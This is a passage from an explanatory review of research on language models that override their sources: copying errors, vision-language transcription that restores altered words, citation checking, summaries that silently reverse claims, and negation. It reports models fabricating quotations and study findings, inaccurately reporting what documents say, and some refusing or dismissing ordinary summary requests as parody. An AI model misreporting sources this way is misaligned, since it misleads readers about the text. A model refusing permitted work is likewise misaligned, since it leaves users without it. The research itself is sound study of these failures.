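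This happens because of how transformers usually copy. An attention head called an induction head takes the last few tokens the model has written, finds the same tokens in the source and makes whatever followed them more likely to be written next. If the source is "a b c a b d" and the model has just written "a b", the next letter could be "c" or "d", and matching the last two letters doesn't determine which. A few letters are usually enough to identify one place in a random string, but every place in a run of 300 identical letters looks the same, so the model can't use the nearby letters to work out when to stop.

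A model could avoid the problem by tracking its position and fetching the 50th source token when it writes the 50th token of the copy. But the distance between a source token and its copy depends on the length of the source, and most transformers represent position in a way that makes fixed distances much easier to use. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, proved that a one-layer transformer whose positional information depends only on relative distance can't copy every string of up to five binary symbols, though two layers are enough in principle. But when the researchers trained small models on the task, the attention patterns showed a mixture of tracking position and matching nearby text, and the models failed on strings longer than those in training.

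Wen and colleagues also tested five commercial models in June 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to reproduce strings made of two symbols and turn lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python lists without changing any values. All five failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and accuracy often fell well below 50% on the longer ones. The researchers turned off extended reasoning for two of the models and set it to low for a third, so the results mostly concern direct copying.

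A further test on three of these models used 1,000-letter strings, made by repeating a block of 4 to 10 letters and then changing letters at random with a probability between 2% and 30%. Accuracy was lower when more of the blocks survived intact. The models may have lost their place. They may also have changed some letters back to fit the pattern, in which case the expectation came from the prompt and not from training. The scoring recorded only whether the whole string was correct, so it can't separate these explanations.

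Improbability alone seems to be a weak cause of copying errors in current models, which copy random strings almost without error even though such strings are about as improbable as text can be. GPT-4 deciphered unlikely messages less accurately than likely ones, but decoding a cipher leaves each letter uncertain, which gives the model's prior more influence, whereas a copied letter appears in the prompt. A random string also has no familiar counterpart that could replace it.

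Statutes have both features that cause copying errors, since many are familiar and their parallel subsections share long stretches of wording. A model that copies by matching recent words could slip from one subsection into its neighbour. This plausibly explains some wrong-subsection errors in the legal benchmark, although a model could also misread the subsection number and start in the wrong place.

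### Transcribing altered words from an image

Many documents reach a language model as scans or photographs. Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) identifies the characters in an image with little or no help from expectations about the language. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, generates the transcription one token at a time, as it generates any other text. Its knowledge of the language helps when the print is faint, but can also lead it to replace an unusual word with a common one.

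Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, built a test called FaithC4 to measure this. They took 1,455 one-page passages of web text in English, Chinese and Korean, and changed about 5% of the characters on each page. In the English documents, they altered words in three ways:

- They shuffled the inner letters, so that "standard" became "sdanartd".
- They substituted letters of similar shape, giving "stsndord".
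- They substituted random letters, giving "xkpmewqi".

They then produced a sharp image of each page, so the altered letters were fully legible, and counted the altered text as the correct answer. They prompted the general-purpose models to extract all the text, without mentioning errors.

The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words on the page. On the English pages, the alterations raised it by less than 0.8 percentage points for the two traditional OCR programs, by 0.1 to 3.4 points for five vision-language models specialised in OCR, and by up to 6.9 points for the eight general-purpose models. The ranking was less consistent in other languages. In Chinese, the error rate of Qwen3-VL-4B did not rise, while that of Tesseract, a traditional program, rose slightly.

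Lee and colleagues checked how many of the errors on shuffled words were the original word, because a higher error rate alone doesn't show that a model restored it. The original word accounted for 27% of Qwen3.5-4B's errors and 59% of those made by olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialised in OCR. Neither the traditional programs nor Google's Gemini-3-Flash made any errors of this kind.

The article describes these percentages as shares of all altered words, but its categories cover only errors and add up to 100%, so they can't include words transcribed correctly. A separate table gives the share of altered words that each system got wrong. Multiplying that share by the percentages here gives an approximate override rate, which is much lower.

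| System | Shuffled words transcribed wrongly | Share of those errors that restored the original | Approximate override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 24% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.0% | 27% | 0.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8% | 59% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46% | 4.8% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the differences between systems to the strength of their language priors. Traditional OCR fits that explanation, but Gemini-3-Flash doesn't fit it easily. It is a general-purpose model with extensive language training, yet it restored no shuffled words, so a language model can evidently read a page without rewriting it. Model size doesn't explain the differences either. Within two families of Qwen models, the effect of the alterations was smallest at 2 billion parameters, largest or close to it at 4 billion,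 and no worse in much bigger models.

#### Effects on neighbouring words

The alterations also caused errors in words that the researchers had left alone. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of words wrong on unaltered pages. When other words on the page were shuffled, it got 2.93% of the untouched words wrong, about seven times as many. Testing on unaltered pages alone would not reveal the difference between Qwen3.5-4B and Gemini-3-Flash, which both got 0.35% of words wrong there. On pages with shuffled words, they got 2.18% and 0.41% of the untouched words wrong, respectively.

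Lee and colleagues suggest that these errors and the rewriting share a mechanism, because models that did more of one tended to do more of the other. The errors on untouched words are harder to interpret, though, because the expected word was already on the page and the model can't have made the error by restoring it. These errors show that unusual text disrupts transcription more widely, but they aren't further evidence that models misread text because of what they expect it to say.

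#### When a shuffled word turns back into the original

The researchers highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B, "What is the highlighted word in this document?" The model gave the original word for 4.9% of shuffled words and 6.0% of words with look-alike letters, but never for random letters. Random strings such as "xkpmewqi" are a useful control because, unlike "sdanartd" (a shuffled "standard"), they don't resemble a particular familiar word. The result fits the conjecture that a prior overrides text mainly when it supplies a specific alternative. It also agrees with the near-perfect copying of random strings in plain text.

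The model still transcribed about a quarter of the random strings incorrectly, so it could avoid the familiar word without reading accurately. Sometimes it answered with a different word from the page. When the highlighted word was "Leonardo", for instance, it answered "innovation", a prominent word in that article, however the researchers had altered the name. Answers unrelated to the highlighted word made up nearly 4% of responses to altered words and 2.8% of responses to unaltered ones, so the alteration probably did not cause most of these errors.

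The 4.9% for shuffled words is about four times the override rate of roughly 1.2% that the same calculation gives for Qwen3-VL-4B on whole pages. The wording of the question may have contributed to the higher rate, since asking for a "word" implies that the answer is a real word.

Short shuffled words were restored to the original more often. The rate was between 7.6% and 10.0% for words of four to six letters, 3.2% for seven letters and zero for eight or more. A short word has few letters to move, so its shuffled form stays close to the original. Lee and colleagues describe the change as a sharp cutoff, but the analysis contains only 20 restored words, two of them with seven letters. A gradual decline would fit the data about as well.

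They also examined the model's internal state just before it began to answer. In several layers, they compared the feed-forward network's outputs for the altered and original words. The outputs were almost identical for the first third of the layers and then diverged. In the last layer, the average similarity was 0.60 for shuffled words, 0.47 for look-alike letters and 0.32 for random letters, where 1 means the outputs point in the same direction. In one early layer, the model's attention to a shuffled word was about twice its attention to the original, so it had not simply overlooked the alteration.

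Of the 20 restored words, 19 were in the quarter of cases where the final-layer output was most similar to the output for the original word. Lee and colleagues conclude that this similarity determines whether the model rewrites, but the similarity may partly result from a choice to rewrite made in earlier layers. At the last layer, the model is about to choose its first output token, so if it is going to write "problem" for "prbolem", its state should already resemble the state that leads to "problem".

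#### Telling the model not to correct

The obvious remedy is to tell the model what kind of copy is wanted. Lee and colleagues gave two models an instruction that warned of typos and scrambled words and told them to transcribe everything exactly, without fixing anything. Without the instruction, shuffled words raised Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate by 2.04 percentage points; with it, they raised the rate by 1.07. For Qwen3.5-4B, the increase fell from 1.48 to 1.04 points. Across the three kinds of alteration, the instruction reduced these increases by roughly 30% to 50%.

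The benefit to a user is smaller than that, because the instruction made both models worse on clean pages. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on unaltered text rose from 0.29% to 0.66%, so its total error rate on pages with shuffled words fell from 2.33% to 1.73%, or by about a quarter. On pages with random letters, the total fell by only about a tenth. The figures also cover every kind of word error, so it isn't possible to tell from them how many of the avoided errors were corrections. Turning on the models' reasoning mode added little, and neither model produced any substantial reasoning about the task.

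### Real misspellings and names in an archive

FaithC4 uses artificial errors on clean pages. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) examines real errors in 175 images from an archive of the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The documents are mostly typewritten reports, scanned from microfilm and often badly degraded. Historians and human-rights investigators use the archive to reconstruct what happened to particular people, so a wrong name can matter more than a page of misspellings.

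The researchers compared 17 systems that they could run on their own computers. If a system accepted free-form instructions, they prompted it to preserve the spelling, invent nothing and mark unreadable text. Vision-language models did best on character error rate, the usual measure. The median rate was 1.72% for Qwen 3.6 with reasoning, 5.74% for docTR, the best traditional program, and 11.86% for Tesseract.

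Some of the remaining errors were spelling corrections. Qwen 3.6 changed the misspelling "avejas" to "abejas", the Spanish for "bees", but left "permamentes" unchanged. Other vision-language models were similarly inconsistent. This inconsistency makes the transcription harder to use than one with every spelling modernised, because a reader can't tell whether a correctly spelled word was correct in the document. DocTR showed no sign of correcting spelling, but it misread characters, so its output wasn't always more faithful to the document.

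More seriously, models replaced people's names with other names and one country with another, while leaving the rest of the sentence intact. In most of these cases the words in the image were clearly legible. Models also added names to lists. Such errors have little effect on standard measures. Replacing a six-letter surname on a page of 3,000 characters adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the character error rate. The transcription reads fluently, so a proofreader without the image has no reason to question the name.

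Several models produced plausible words for a patch of the image that contained no readable text, and the words differed between models. This is invention rather than prior-driven misreading, because there was no clear text to contradict. Replacing a legible name fits the definition better, provided the model expected the new name. Gardella and colleagues think it did, because the substitutes were of the same type as the originals and suited the sentence, but they did not measure the probability the models assigned to each name. Their error analysis shows that these substitutions occur in real documents despite an instruction to preserve the text. Because it gives examples without rates, it does not establish how often they occur.

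### Checking whether a page contains a quotation

A lawyer may also use a model to check a quotation that someone else has copied. American legal citations often include the page of the judgment that supports a claim. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether models can check these citations reliably. Each model received a paragraph from a court opinion or a lawyer's brief with one citation marked, and the text of the cited page. It had to decide whether the page supported the claim and explain its answer.

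To create errors, Verma either replaced the cited case with an unrelated one or kept the case and changed the page number. The 14 model configurations tested caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort still missed 40% of the wrong pages in opinions and 18% in briefs. Some of these misses may have been correct answers, because a neighbouring page can support a claim by chance. On a sample of 23 citations from each type of document, three legal analysts agreed with 88% of the intended labels for opinions and 84% for briefs.

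When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page, about two-thirds of its explanations included a false claim that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something. Most of the wrong-page items contained a direct quotation. In 92% of the quotation items that GPT-5 accepted, the quoted words were not on the page, which a simple text search would have shown.

One item concerned a securities case about a Trump casino. The paragraph cited the case for the principle that statements "must be analyzed in context". The principle is on page 364, but Verma supplied page 371, which discusses competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and put quotation marks around a sentence about considering an alleged misrepresentation in context, but no such sentence appears on page 371.

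Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told the model to check that quoted words appear on the page and not to claim that a page expressly states something unless those words or a close paraphrase are there. With this prompt, GPT-5 caught 69% of wrong pages in opinions, up from 56%, but it also rejected 17% of valid citations, up from 12%. All 14 configurations showed this trade-off to some degree. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected three times as many valid citations, going from 12% to 36%.

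It is unclear how much the prior contributes to these errors. Verma suggests that the models accept a page because it concerns the right topic. Pages of the same judgment share parties, facts and legal vocabulary, and detection did get worse as the overlap grew. For court opinions, the models caught 74% to 93% of errors when Verma substituted another case cited in the same document, which is between the detection rates for unrelated cases and wrong pages.

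Memory of the judgment would produce much the same pattern. A model that had learned the casino opinion, including that the case supports the principle, might attribute the remembered passage to whichever page it received, which would be a prior-driven misreading. The expectation could also come from the prompt, since the paragraph under review contains the quotation and attributes it to the page. GPT-5 might then have paraphrased the lawyer's claim without any memory of the case.

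Two comparisons would help separate these explanations. If GPT-5's invented sentences closely matched the wording of the original page, memory would be the likelier source. If the model reported finding missing text just as often in judgments issued after its training data ends, memory of the cases could not be the main cause.

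## Summaries that correct what the source says

To summarise a text, a model chooses which statements to keep and then rewords them. The prior can change the content during the rewording, as in the example of the student's work, where the model changed an American Confucius into a Chinese one.

Unlike a copy, a summary can usually leave out a detail without anyone objecting. A low rate of corrections may therefore mean that a model reports its source accurately, or only that it seldom mentions the altered detail.

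### Swapped names in encyclopedia texts

Li and colleagues measured harmful factuality on 1,000 passages from a Wikipedia dataset that marks every named entity, such as a person, place or organisation. They replaced these names in two ways.

1. **Embedding noise.** BERT, an early Google language model, represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that places words with similar uses close together. The researchers averaged the embeddings of the words in a name, added a little random noise and took the vocabulary item closest to the result. "Einstein" might become "Bohr".
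2. **Instruction.** They asked GPT-4o for a substitute of the same type and similar length that was not a synonym. "Albert Einstein" might become "Isaac Newton".

Eight models from OpenAI and Meta then summarised the altered passages, rephrased them or answered questions about them. A program searched each summary and rephrasing for the original and altered names. It classed the output as faithful if only the altered name appeared and as harmful factuality if only the original did. Outputs with both names and outputs with neither each had their own class.

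Of every 100 names replaced by embedding noise, GPT-4o's summaries left out about 83, kept the altered form of 11, restored the original form of 5 and gave both forms of 1. Its override rate was therefore about 5%. Among the replaced names that appeared in the summaries, however, about 5 in 17, or nearly a third, were silently corrected. This second rate is more relevant to someone reading a summary. The table gives both rates, the second calculated from the published ones.

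| Model | Embedding noise: share of all replaced names restored | Embedding noise: share of mentioned names restored | Instruction: share of all replaced names restored | Instruction: share of mentioned names restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 33% | 2.5% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 32% | 2.1% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 19% | 1.5% | 8% |
| o1 | 3.9% | 25% | 1.9% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 7.7% | 41% | 3.5% | 14% |
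| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% | 20% | 1.9% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 13% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.9% | 6% | 1.5% | 5% |

The method of replacement matters about as much as the model. One likely reason is that the noise method replaces even a name of several words with a single vocabulary item, so its substitutes may fit the sentence badly and look like mistakes. A substitute can also be a variant of the original word. If the noise method changed "Chinese" to "China", a summary that changed it back through ordinary rewording would count as a correction. The instruction method rules out synonyms and replaces each name with another of the same type, so its lower correction rates are probably the better estimate.

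Li and colleagues conclude that larger models correct more because they have learned more about the world. The Llama results support this under embedding noise, where the share of mentioned names restored rises from 6% at 1 billion parameters to 20% at 8 billion. With instructed replacements, the share hardly changes with model size. GPT-4o also corrected more than GPT-4o-mini, but o4-mini, one of OpenAI's compact models, had the highest rate. It is also a reasoning model, although Li and colleagues describe such models as more resistant to the error.

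They also report that replaced names near the start of a passage are the most likely to be restored. With embedding noise, GPT-4o's summaries restored 11.8% of replaced names from the first quarter of a passage, 2.4% from the middle half and 1.0% from the last quarter. Much of this difference is because summaries draw mostly on the opening. When GPT-4o rephrased the passages, which required it to keep most of the content, it restored 18.0%, 16.6% and 13.7%.

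The error was more common in question answering. The researchers kept only questions the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. When GPT-4.1 had to choose between the two names, it chose the one in the text for 64% of instructed replacements and 40% of those made with noise. But the prompt always listed the original name first, so a preference for the first option would have the same effect as a preference for memory.

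To find out how corrections arise, Li and colleagues examined outputs that contained both names and described three mechanisms:

- **Error correction.** Given a text that calls Kilimanjaro the highest mountain in the world, the model writes that Everest, not Kilimanjaro, is the highest.
- **Mixed references.** The model treats two names for one thing as two things, or confuses two things that share a name.
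- **Conflation.** The model puts both names into an event that neither text describes, for example by giving two actors the lead in the same film.

GPT-4.1 then rated how strongly each mechanism appeared in a sample of outputs. For its own summaries under embedding noise, it scored error correction at 2.1 out of 5 and the other two at about 1.1. Summaries from some other models showed more conflation. These categories describe roughly 1% of the replaced names. It is unknown whether the same mechanisms produce silent corrections, because a silent correction leaves only the original name to examine.

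A short instruction to use only the context and knowledge in the given text cut the rate of harmful factuality in summaries by about half for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. For GPT-4.1 under embedding noise, the rate fell from over 5% to below 2.5%.

### Documents whose main claim conflicts with the prior

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, changed a passage's main claim rather than a single name, which is often incidental. Their dataset, FaithConflict, contains 940 pairs of documents, with an average length of about 264 words. The documents in each pair are identical except for the claim, which is presented as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions and repeated in three places. The confirming version might state that the Earth orbits the Sun, which agrees with what models have learned, and the opposing version that the Sun orbits the Earth. The model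 has to summarise each document in one sentence.

The main measure is the difference between two rates:

faithfulness gap = faithful summaries of confirming documents (%) − faithful summaries of opposing documents (%)

Llama-3.1 8B, for instance, summarised 97.1% of the confirming documents faithfully and 89.9% of the opposing ones, a gap of 7.2 percentage points. Of the 940 pairs, the model was faithful only to the confirming version in 89 and only to the opposing version in 21. The difference, 68 pairs, is also 7.2% of the total. Subtracting removes mistakes unrelated to the claim's truth, such as a generally careless summary.

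Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 checkpoints (saved versions of models), including several from different stages of the same model's training. All of them had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 points for an early version of the open model Tulu-3 8B to 32.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (99.0% against 66.7%).

The gap depended heavily on the subject. It averaged 30.7 points on what the researchers call safety topics (health misinformation, pseudoscience and stereotypes about social groups), 16.8 points on plain facts and mathematics, and −0.4 on contested questions of politics, history and science. The figure for facts and mathematics is the most relevant to prior-driven misreading. A model has no safety reason to object to a wrong integral, so the gap there must come mostly from what the model expects the answer to be.

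A second language model, Qwen-2.5 32B, sorted the summaries into eight classes. On a sample of 100 summaries, it always agreed with the majority of five human raters about whether a summary was faithful. The invented examples below show how the classes differ for a document claiming that the Sun orbits the Earth.

| Class | Example | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | "A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth." | Faithful |
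| Separate disclaimer | "A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. [Note: this contradicts established astronomy.]" | Faithful |
| Hedging | "A study claims that the Sun orbits the Earth." | Unfaithful |
| Editorial label | "A study falsely reports that the Sun orbits the Earth." | Unfaithful |
| Appended correction | "A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the Earth orbits the Sun." | Unfaithful |
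| Reframing | "This parody of a scientific study puts the Sun in orbit around the Earth." | Unfaithful |
| Refusal | "I can't summarise this document." | Unfaithful |
| Silent reversal | "A study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun." | Unfaithful |

Only the last class, the silent reversal, fully fits the definition of prior-driven misreading. Its reader believes that the study found the opposite of what the document says. In most of the other "unfaithful" classes, the reader can still tell what the document says.

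### What post-training does to the gap

Checkpoints from successive stages of post-training are public for Tulu-3 and OLMo-3, another open model family, so researchers can see when the gap appears. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example responses. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematical ones.

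| Model | Gap after supervised fine-tuning | Gap after preference optimisation | Gap after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The type of error also changed. During preference optimisation, the share of Tulu-3 70B's summaries on safety topics that silently reversed an opposing claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%, so the model did not become visibly more cautious.

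The finding that larger models have larger gaps also does not hold at every one of these stages. In the finished Llama-3.1 models, the gap grew from 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters to 26.1 at 70 billion, and Zahraei and colleagues describe this as a general pattern. But after supervised fine-tuning alone, the larger Tulu-3 model had the smaller gap. Size may matter mainly because it affects how strongly a model responds to the later training.

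#### Testing the proposed cause

Zahraei and colleagues propose that the preference data penalise faithful summaries of harmful claims. If a pair contains an accurate summary of a racist document and a softened one, a rater asked to prefer harmless and helpful answers may reject the accurate one. The model would then learn to alter such claims, and could also alter other claims that conflict with its prior.

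They tested this by repeating the Tulu-3 training on a Llama base model, with and without the examples that a classifier had marked as related to safety. The final gap on safety topics was 40.4 points with the full data and 32.9 without the safety examples. The safety data therefore caused part of the effect, but about four-fifths of the gap remained without it. On facts and mathematics, the gap rose from 20.8 to 25.0 when the safety examples were removed. The paper calls safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety topics, which is more than this result supports.

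A second test used the Tulu-3 reward model, which was trained on preference data to score responses. For each document, the researchers wrote a faithful and an unfaithful response in two formats. The faithful response scored higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested subjects and 78.6% on safety topics. They take this to mean that the training signal for faithfulness is weakest on the topics where models are least faithful.

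The detailed results fit that reading poorly. On average across the two social stereotype categories, the reward model preferred the faithful response about 86% of the time, yet Tulu-3 70B summarised only 33% of those documents faithfully after preference optimisation. On plain factual errors, by contrast, the reward model preferred the unfaithful response in 77% of pairs. Preference data may therefore teach a general habit of stating what is true, with the safety examples adding to it. A further comparison, using summaries that models had actually written, found a slight but not statistically significant preference for unfaithful summaries on safety topics.

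The researchers also retrained Tulu-3 8B with new preference pairs in which the faithful summary of an opposing document was always the preferred one. This gave a gap of 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the standard model after preference optimisation, which shows that the choice of pairs matters. But the checkpoint they started from, before any preference optimisation, had a gap of only 6.3 points under the same prompt, so even training on faithful summaries did not narrow the gap. They did not measure how the change affected safety or general ability.

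#### Why contested topics show almost no gap

There was almost no gap on contested topics, which serves as the main control. The document format and the request for a single sentence were the same on every topic, so they don't cause the effect. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that a model overrides a source only when it holds a confident belief. This fits the conjecture that a prior is most harmful when it supplies a specific competing answer.

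The contested set includes the claims that slavery gave enslaved people food, shelter and protection, and that the Armenian genocide is a disputed claim exaggerated for political purposes. A model would presumably have learned strong objections to both, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised 98.4% of the opposing documents in this set, including most of the historical ones. A confident belief may therefore be necessary for a model to override what a source says, but not enough to cause it.

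The gap also measures only the difference between two rates, so similar error rates on both sides cancel out. After preference optimisation, Tulu-3 70B silently reversed 5.6% of opposing claims on contested topics and 5.9% of supposedly confirming ones. A gap near zero means that the model treated both sides of a dispute alike, but it may still have misreported some documents on each side.

### Silent reversals and visible objections

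Two models with similar gaps can pose very different risks to readers. The table shows how five checkpoints handled opposing documents on safety topics, where the differences are largest.

| Checkpoint | Faithfulness gap (points) | Refusals | Silent reversals | Silent reversals when told to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 70B, before preference optimisation | 7.5 | 0% | 6.2% | 2.6% |
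| Tulu-3 70B, after preference optimisation | 63.4 | 0% | 46.9% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 44.3 | 0% | 27.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | 39.6 | 1.3% | 14.5% | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.0 | 46.6% | 1.3% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the largest overall gap of any checkpoint, but it rarely reversed a claim silently. Refusals made up more than half of its unfaithful responses across all topics. Refusals and the corrections it appended on facts and mathematics together made up at least three-quarters. A user whose request fails knows to look at the document. Someone processing thousands of documents automatically may still lose the most important ones, but can count the failures.

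GPT-4o refused less often but more often reversed what the source said. When given a document claiming that people with mental illness are inherently dangerous, it wrote that a major international collaboration had found no empirical evidence for the claim, even though the prompt had told it to report only what the document stated. The sentence is sound as a statement about mental illness, but GPT-4o invented the finding and attributed it to the study.

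The high rates of silent reversal may depend on the documents' official style. When Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, they found only two silent reversals in 4,592 responses. With the direct prompt, 37% to 46% of the summaries still counted as unfaithful, most often because of hedging. That label is harsh for this kind of source, because the judge was instructed to treat "claims" and "according to the document" as signs of hedging, and "the post claims" is an accurate way to describe an anonymous post. The posts also averaged only 38 words and had no confirming versions as a baseline.

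Asking models to extract the document's conclusion in the document's own words, instead of summarising it, did not always narrow the gap. The gap was at most 12.1 points for every open-weight model tested, though for some it was wider than with summaries. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose to 45.4 points, the largest in the study. The freedom that summarising allows is therefore not the only cause, at least for that model. The problem also differs from the word-level rewriting seen in transcription, which occurs even when the changed word makes no claim that could be true or false.

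### The effect of reasoning before summarising

Zahraei and colleagues also asked the models to think step by step about what the document claimed before summarising it. The gap widened in 17 of the 22 checkpoints, growing from 26.1 to 40.7 points in Llama-3.1 70B. They conclude that reasoning reduces faithfulness.

However, reasoning reduced silent reversals by half or more in four of the five checkpoints and by almost half in the fifth (last column of the table). Llama-3.1 70B instead hedged or appended a correction more often. Reasoning seems to have turned some hidden changes into visible ones, which count equally in the gap but are much less likely to mislead. On the Reddit posts, reasoning reduced the average rate of unfaithful summaries from 40.9% to 30.5%.

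Unusually, Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised only 10.3% of the opposing documents faithfully after reasoning. It often described the document as a fabrication or parody, and did so in 57.5% of its responses on safety topics. It also treated true claims as suspect, so its rate of faithful summaries for confirming documents fell from 99.0% to 42.4%. Both rates fell together, so the gap between them stayed at about 32 points and does not show the decline.

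The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal that they had changed what the source said. In 65% of its reasoning on opposing documents, Claude argued that the source was misinformation and used this to justify not reporting it, so a reader could at least see what had happened. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning any change. In one case, the document claimed that same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children. GPT-4o's reasoning listed the study's details and then stated that the results showed no evidence of this, reversing the claim in what looked like a plain description of the source.

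These models rarely changed a claim in the summary after planning in their reasoning to report it. The misreading usually begins before they write the final sentence.

### Whether a model should correct its source

The case for correction is that many people who ask for a summary want to learn about the subject and will never see the original. If the document falsely states that a vaccine causes autism, a faithful summary repeats the falsehood in fluent and confident language. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk subjects, describes detecting and correcting false facts in prompts as increasingly essential, partly because of the growing volume of AI-generated content. Mo and colleagues altered trial reports to feature toxic treatments, and their results show how far a model can follow a text without objecting.

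Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, treat the failure to correct a false claim as the error. They gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine work request. The models corrected between 80% and 99% of the claims when they were presented alone. When the same claims appeared inside a work request, Qwen3.5-Plus went along with 19% of those it had previously corrected, and GPT-5.1 went along with 90%.

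These percentages probably overstate how often a single request would have this effect, since the researchers tried up to ten framings of each claim and the median number of attempts before a model complied ranged from one to four. The requests also discouraged unsolicited comments, so models that stayed silent were partly following instructions. But the main comparison is sound, because the false claim was the same in both conditions. It shows that a model's silence about an error is weak evidence that it would miss the error if asked.

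The two research groups adjusted models' internal states in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues pushed Qwen3.5-9B towards correction and raised its correction rate from 0% to 58.2% on claims it had previously left uncorrected. Zahraei and colleagues pushed Gemma-3 27B towards reporting what the source says and raised its faithfulness from 76% to 93% on 100 documents. Each change is an improvement only for some requests, because a model should correct false claims when a user wants advice but report them as written when the user wants to know what a document says.

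Zahraei and colleagues limit their criticism to requests about what a source says. They agree that a model should intervene when someone asks whether to drink bleach. But a request for a summary doesn't always reveal its purpose. A patient and a researcher studying misinformation might ask for a summary of the same article in the same words.

A faithful report followed by a clearly marked note serves both the researcher, who learns what the article claims, and the patient, who learns that the claim is wrong. Keeping the correction separate also limits the damage when the model is wrong, as GPT-4o was about the maximum dose of olanzapine, because the reader can still see what the source says.

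The sentence about Everest and Kilimanjaro mentions both mountains, but readers cannot tell from it that the source called Kilimanjaro the highest. An appended correction can be as informative as a disclaimer, although FaithConflict counts only the disclaimer as faithful. In either case, the reader needs an accurate statement of the source's claim, kept separate from the model's disagreement.

Few of the models added a separate disclaimer without being asked. Gemma-3 27B added one to 24.4% of its summaries of opposing documents on safety topics, but across all topics GPT-4o did so for 0.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 2.1%. Strict instructions can suppress these disclaimers. When Zahraei and colleagues told the models to report only what the document stated and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement, Gemma-3 12B stopped adding them. Its faithfulness on social stereotypes also fell from 86.9%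 to 60.6%, because the model did not simply drop the note and keep the claims as stated. The same instruction raised faithfulness on opposing documents from 78.6% to 96.1% for GPT-4o and from 66.7% to 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither this instruction nor the one from Li and colleagues gave the models a separate place to disagree, so the experiments do not show how well models would follow a request for both a faithful report and a marked note.

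## Negations that are read but do not change the answer

Suppose a law requires an agency to publish its list of licensed firms, and the legislature changes "shall publish" to "shall not publish". The duty becomes a ban, but every other word in the section stays the same. A model reading the amended section has only the word "not" as evidence of the new rule, and the other words still fit the old one.

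A model can get a negated sentence wrong in two ways. It may process the sentence as if "not" were absent, or it may detect the negation but still give the expected answer because the negation's effect is too weak to override it. In the second case, a model could correctly list every prohibition in a statute, including one against an agency publishing its list, and then tell the agency to publish it. Both failures produce the same wrong answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which one occurred.

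The problem is older than chatbots. Kassner and Schütze (2019) found in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* that models of that time completed "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" in much the same way. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026), Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models could be even less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and that only instruction tuning eased the problem.

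### What is not the capital of Spain?

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that current models often answer "Madrid" when asked to name a city that is not the capital of Spain. They took questions from six existing test sets: two on general facts, two that require reasoning about people with invented names, and two about images. They added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to each question and changed nothing else. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then screened the question pairs for grammar, ambiguity and unintended changes of meaning, which left 105,048 of 126,756. Many of the rejected questions used "never", which can add a claim about time.

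A pair counted only if the model had answered the original question correctly, so ignorance can't explain a repeated answer. The share of pairs on which the model repeated its answer when the question was negated is therefore similar to an override rate. This share averaged between 37% and 71%, depending on the model. The table gives this average and the results for three of the individual test sets.

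| Model | Average | General facts (PopQA) | Invented families (PhantomWiki) | Invented names (SynthWorlds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | 59.2% | 33.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 41.9% | 49.6% | 57.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% | 31.8% | 29.9% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 56.7% | 73.2% | 67.8% |
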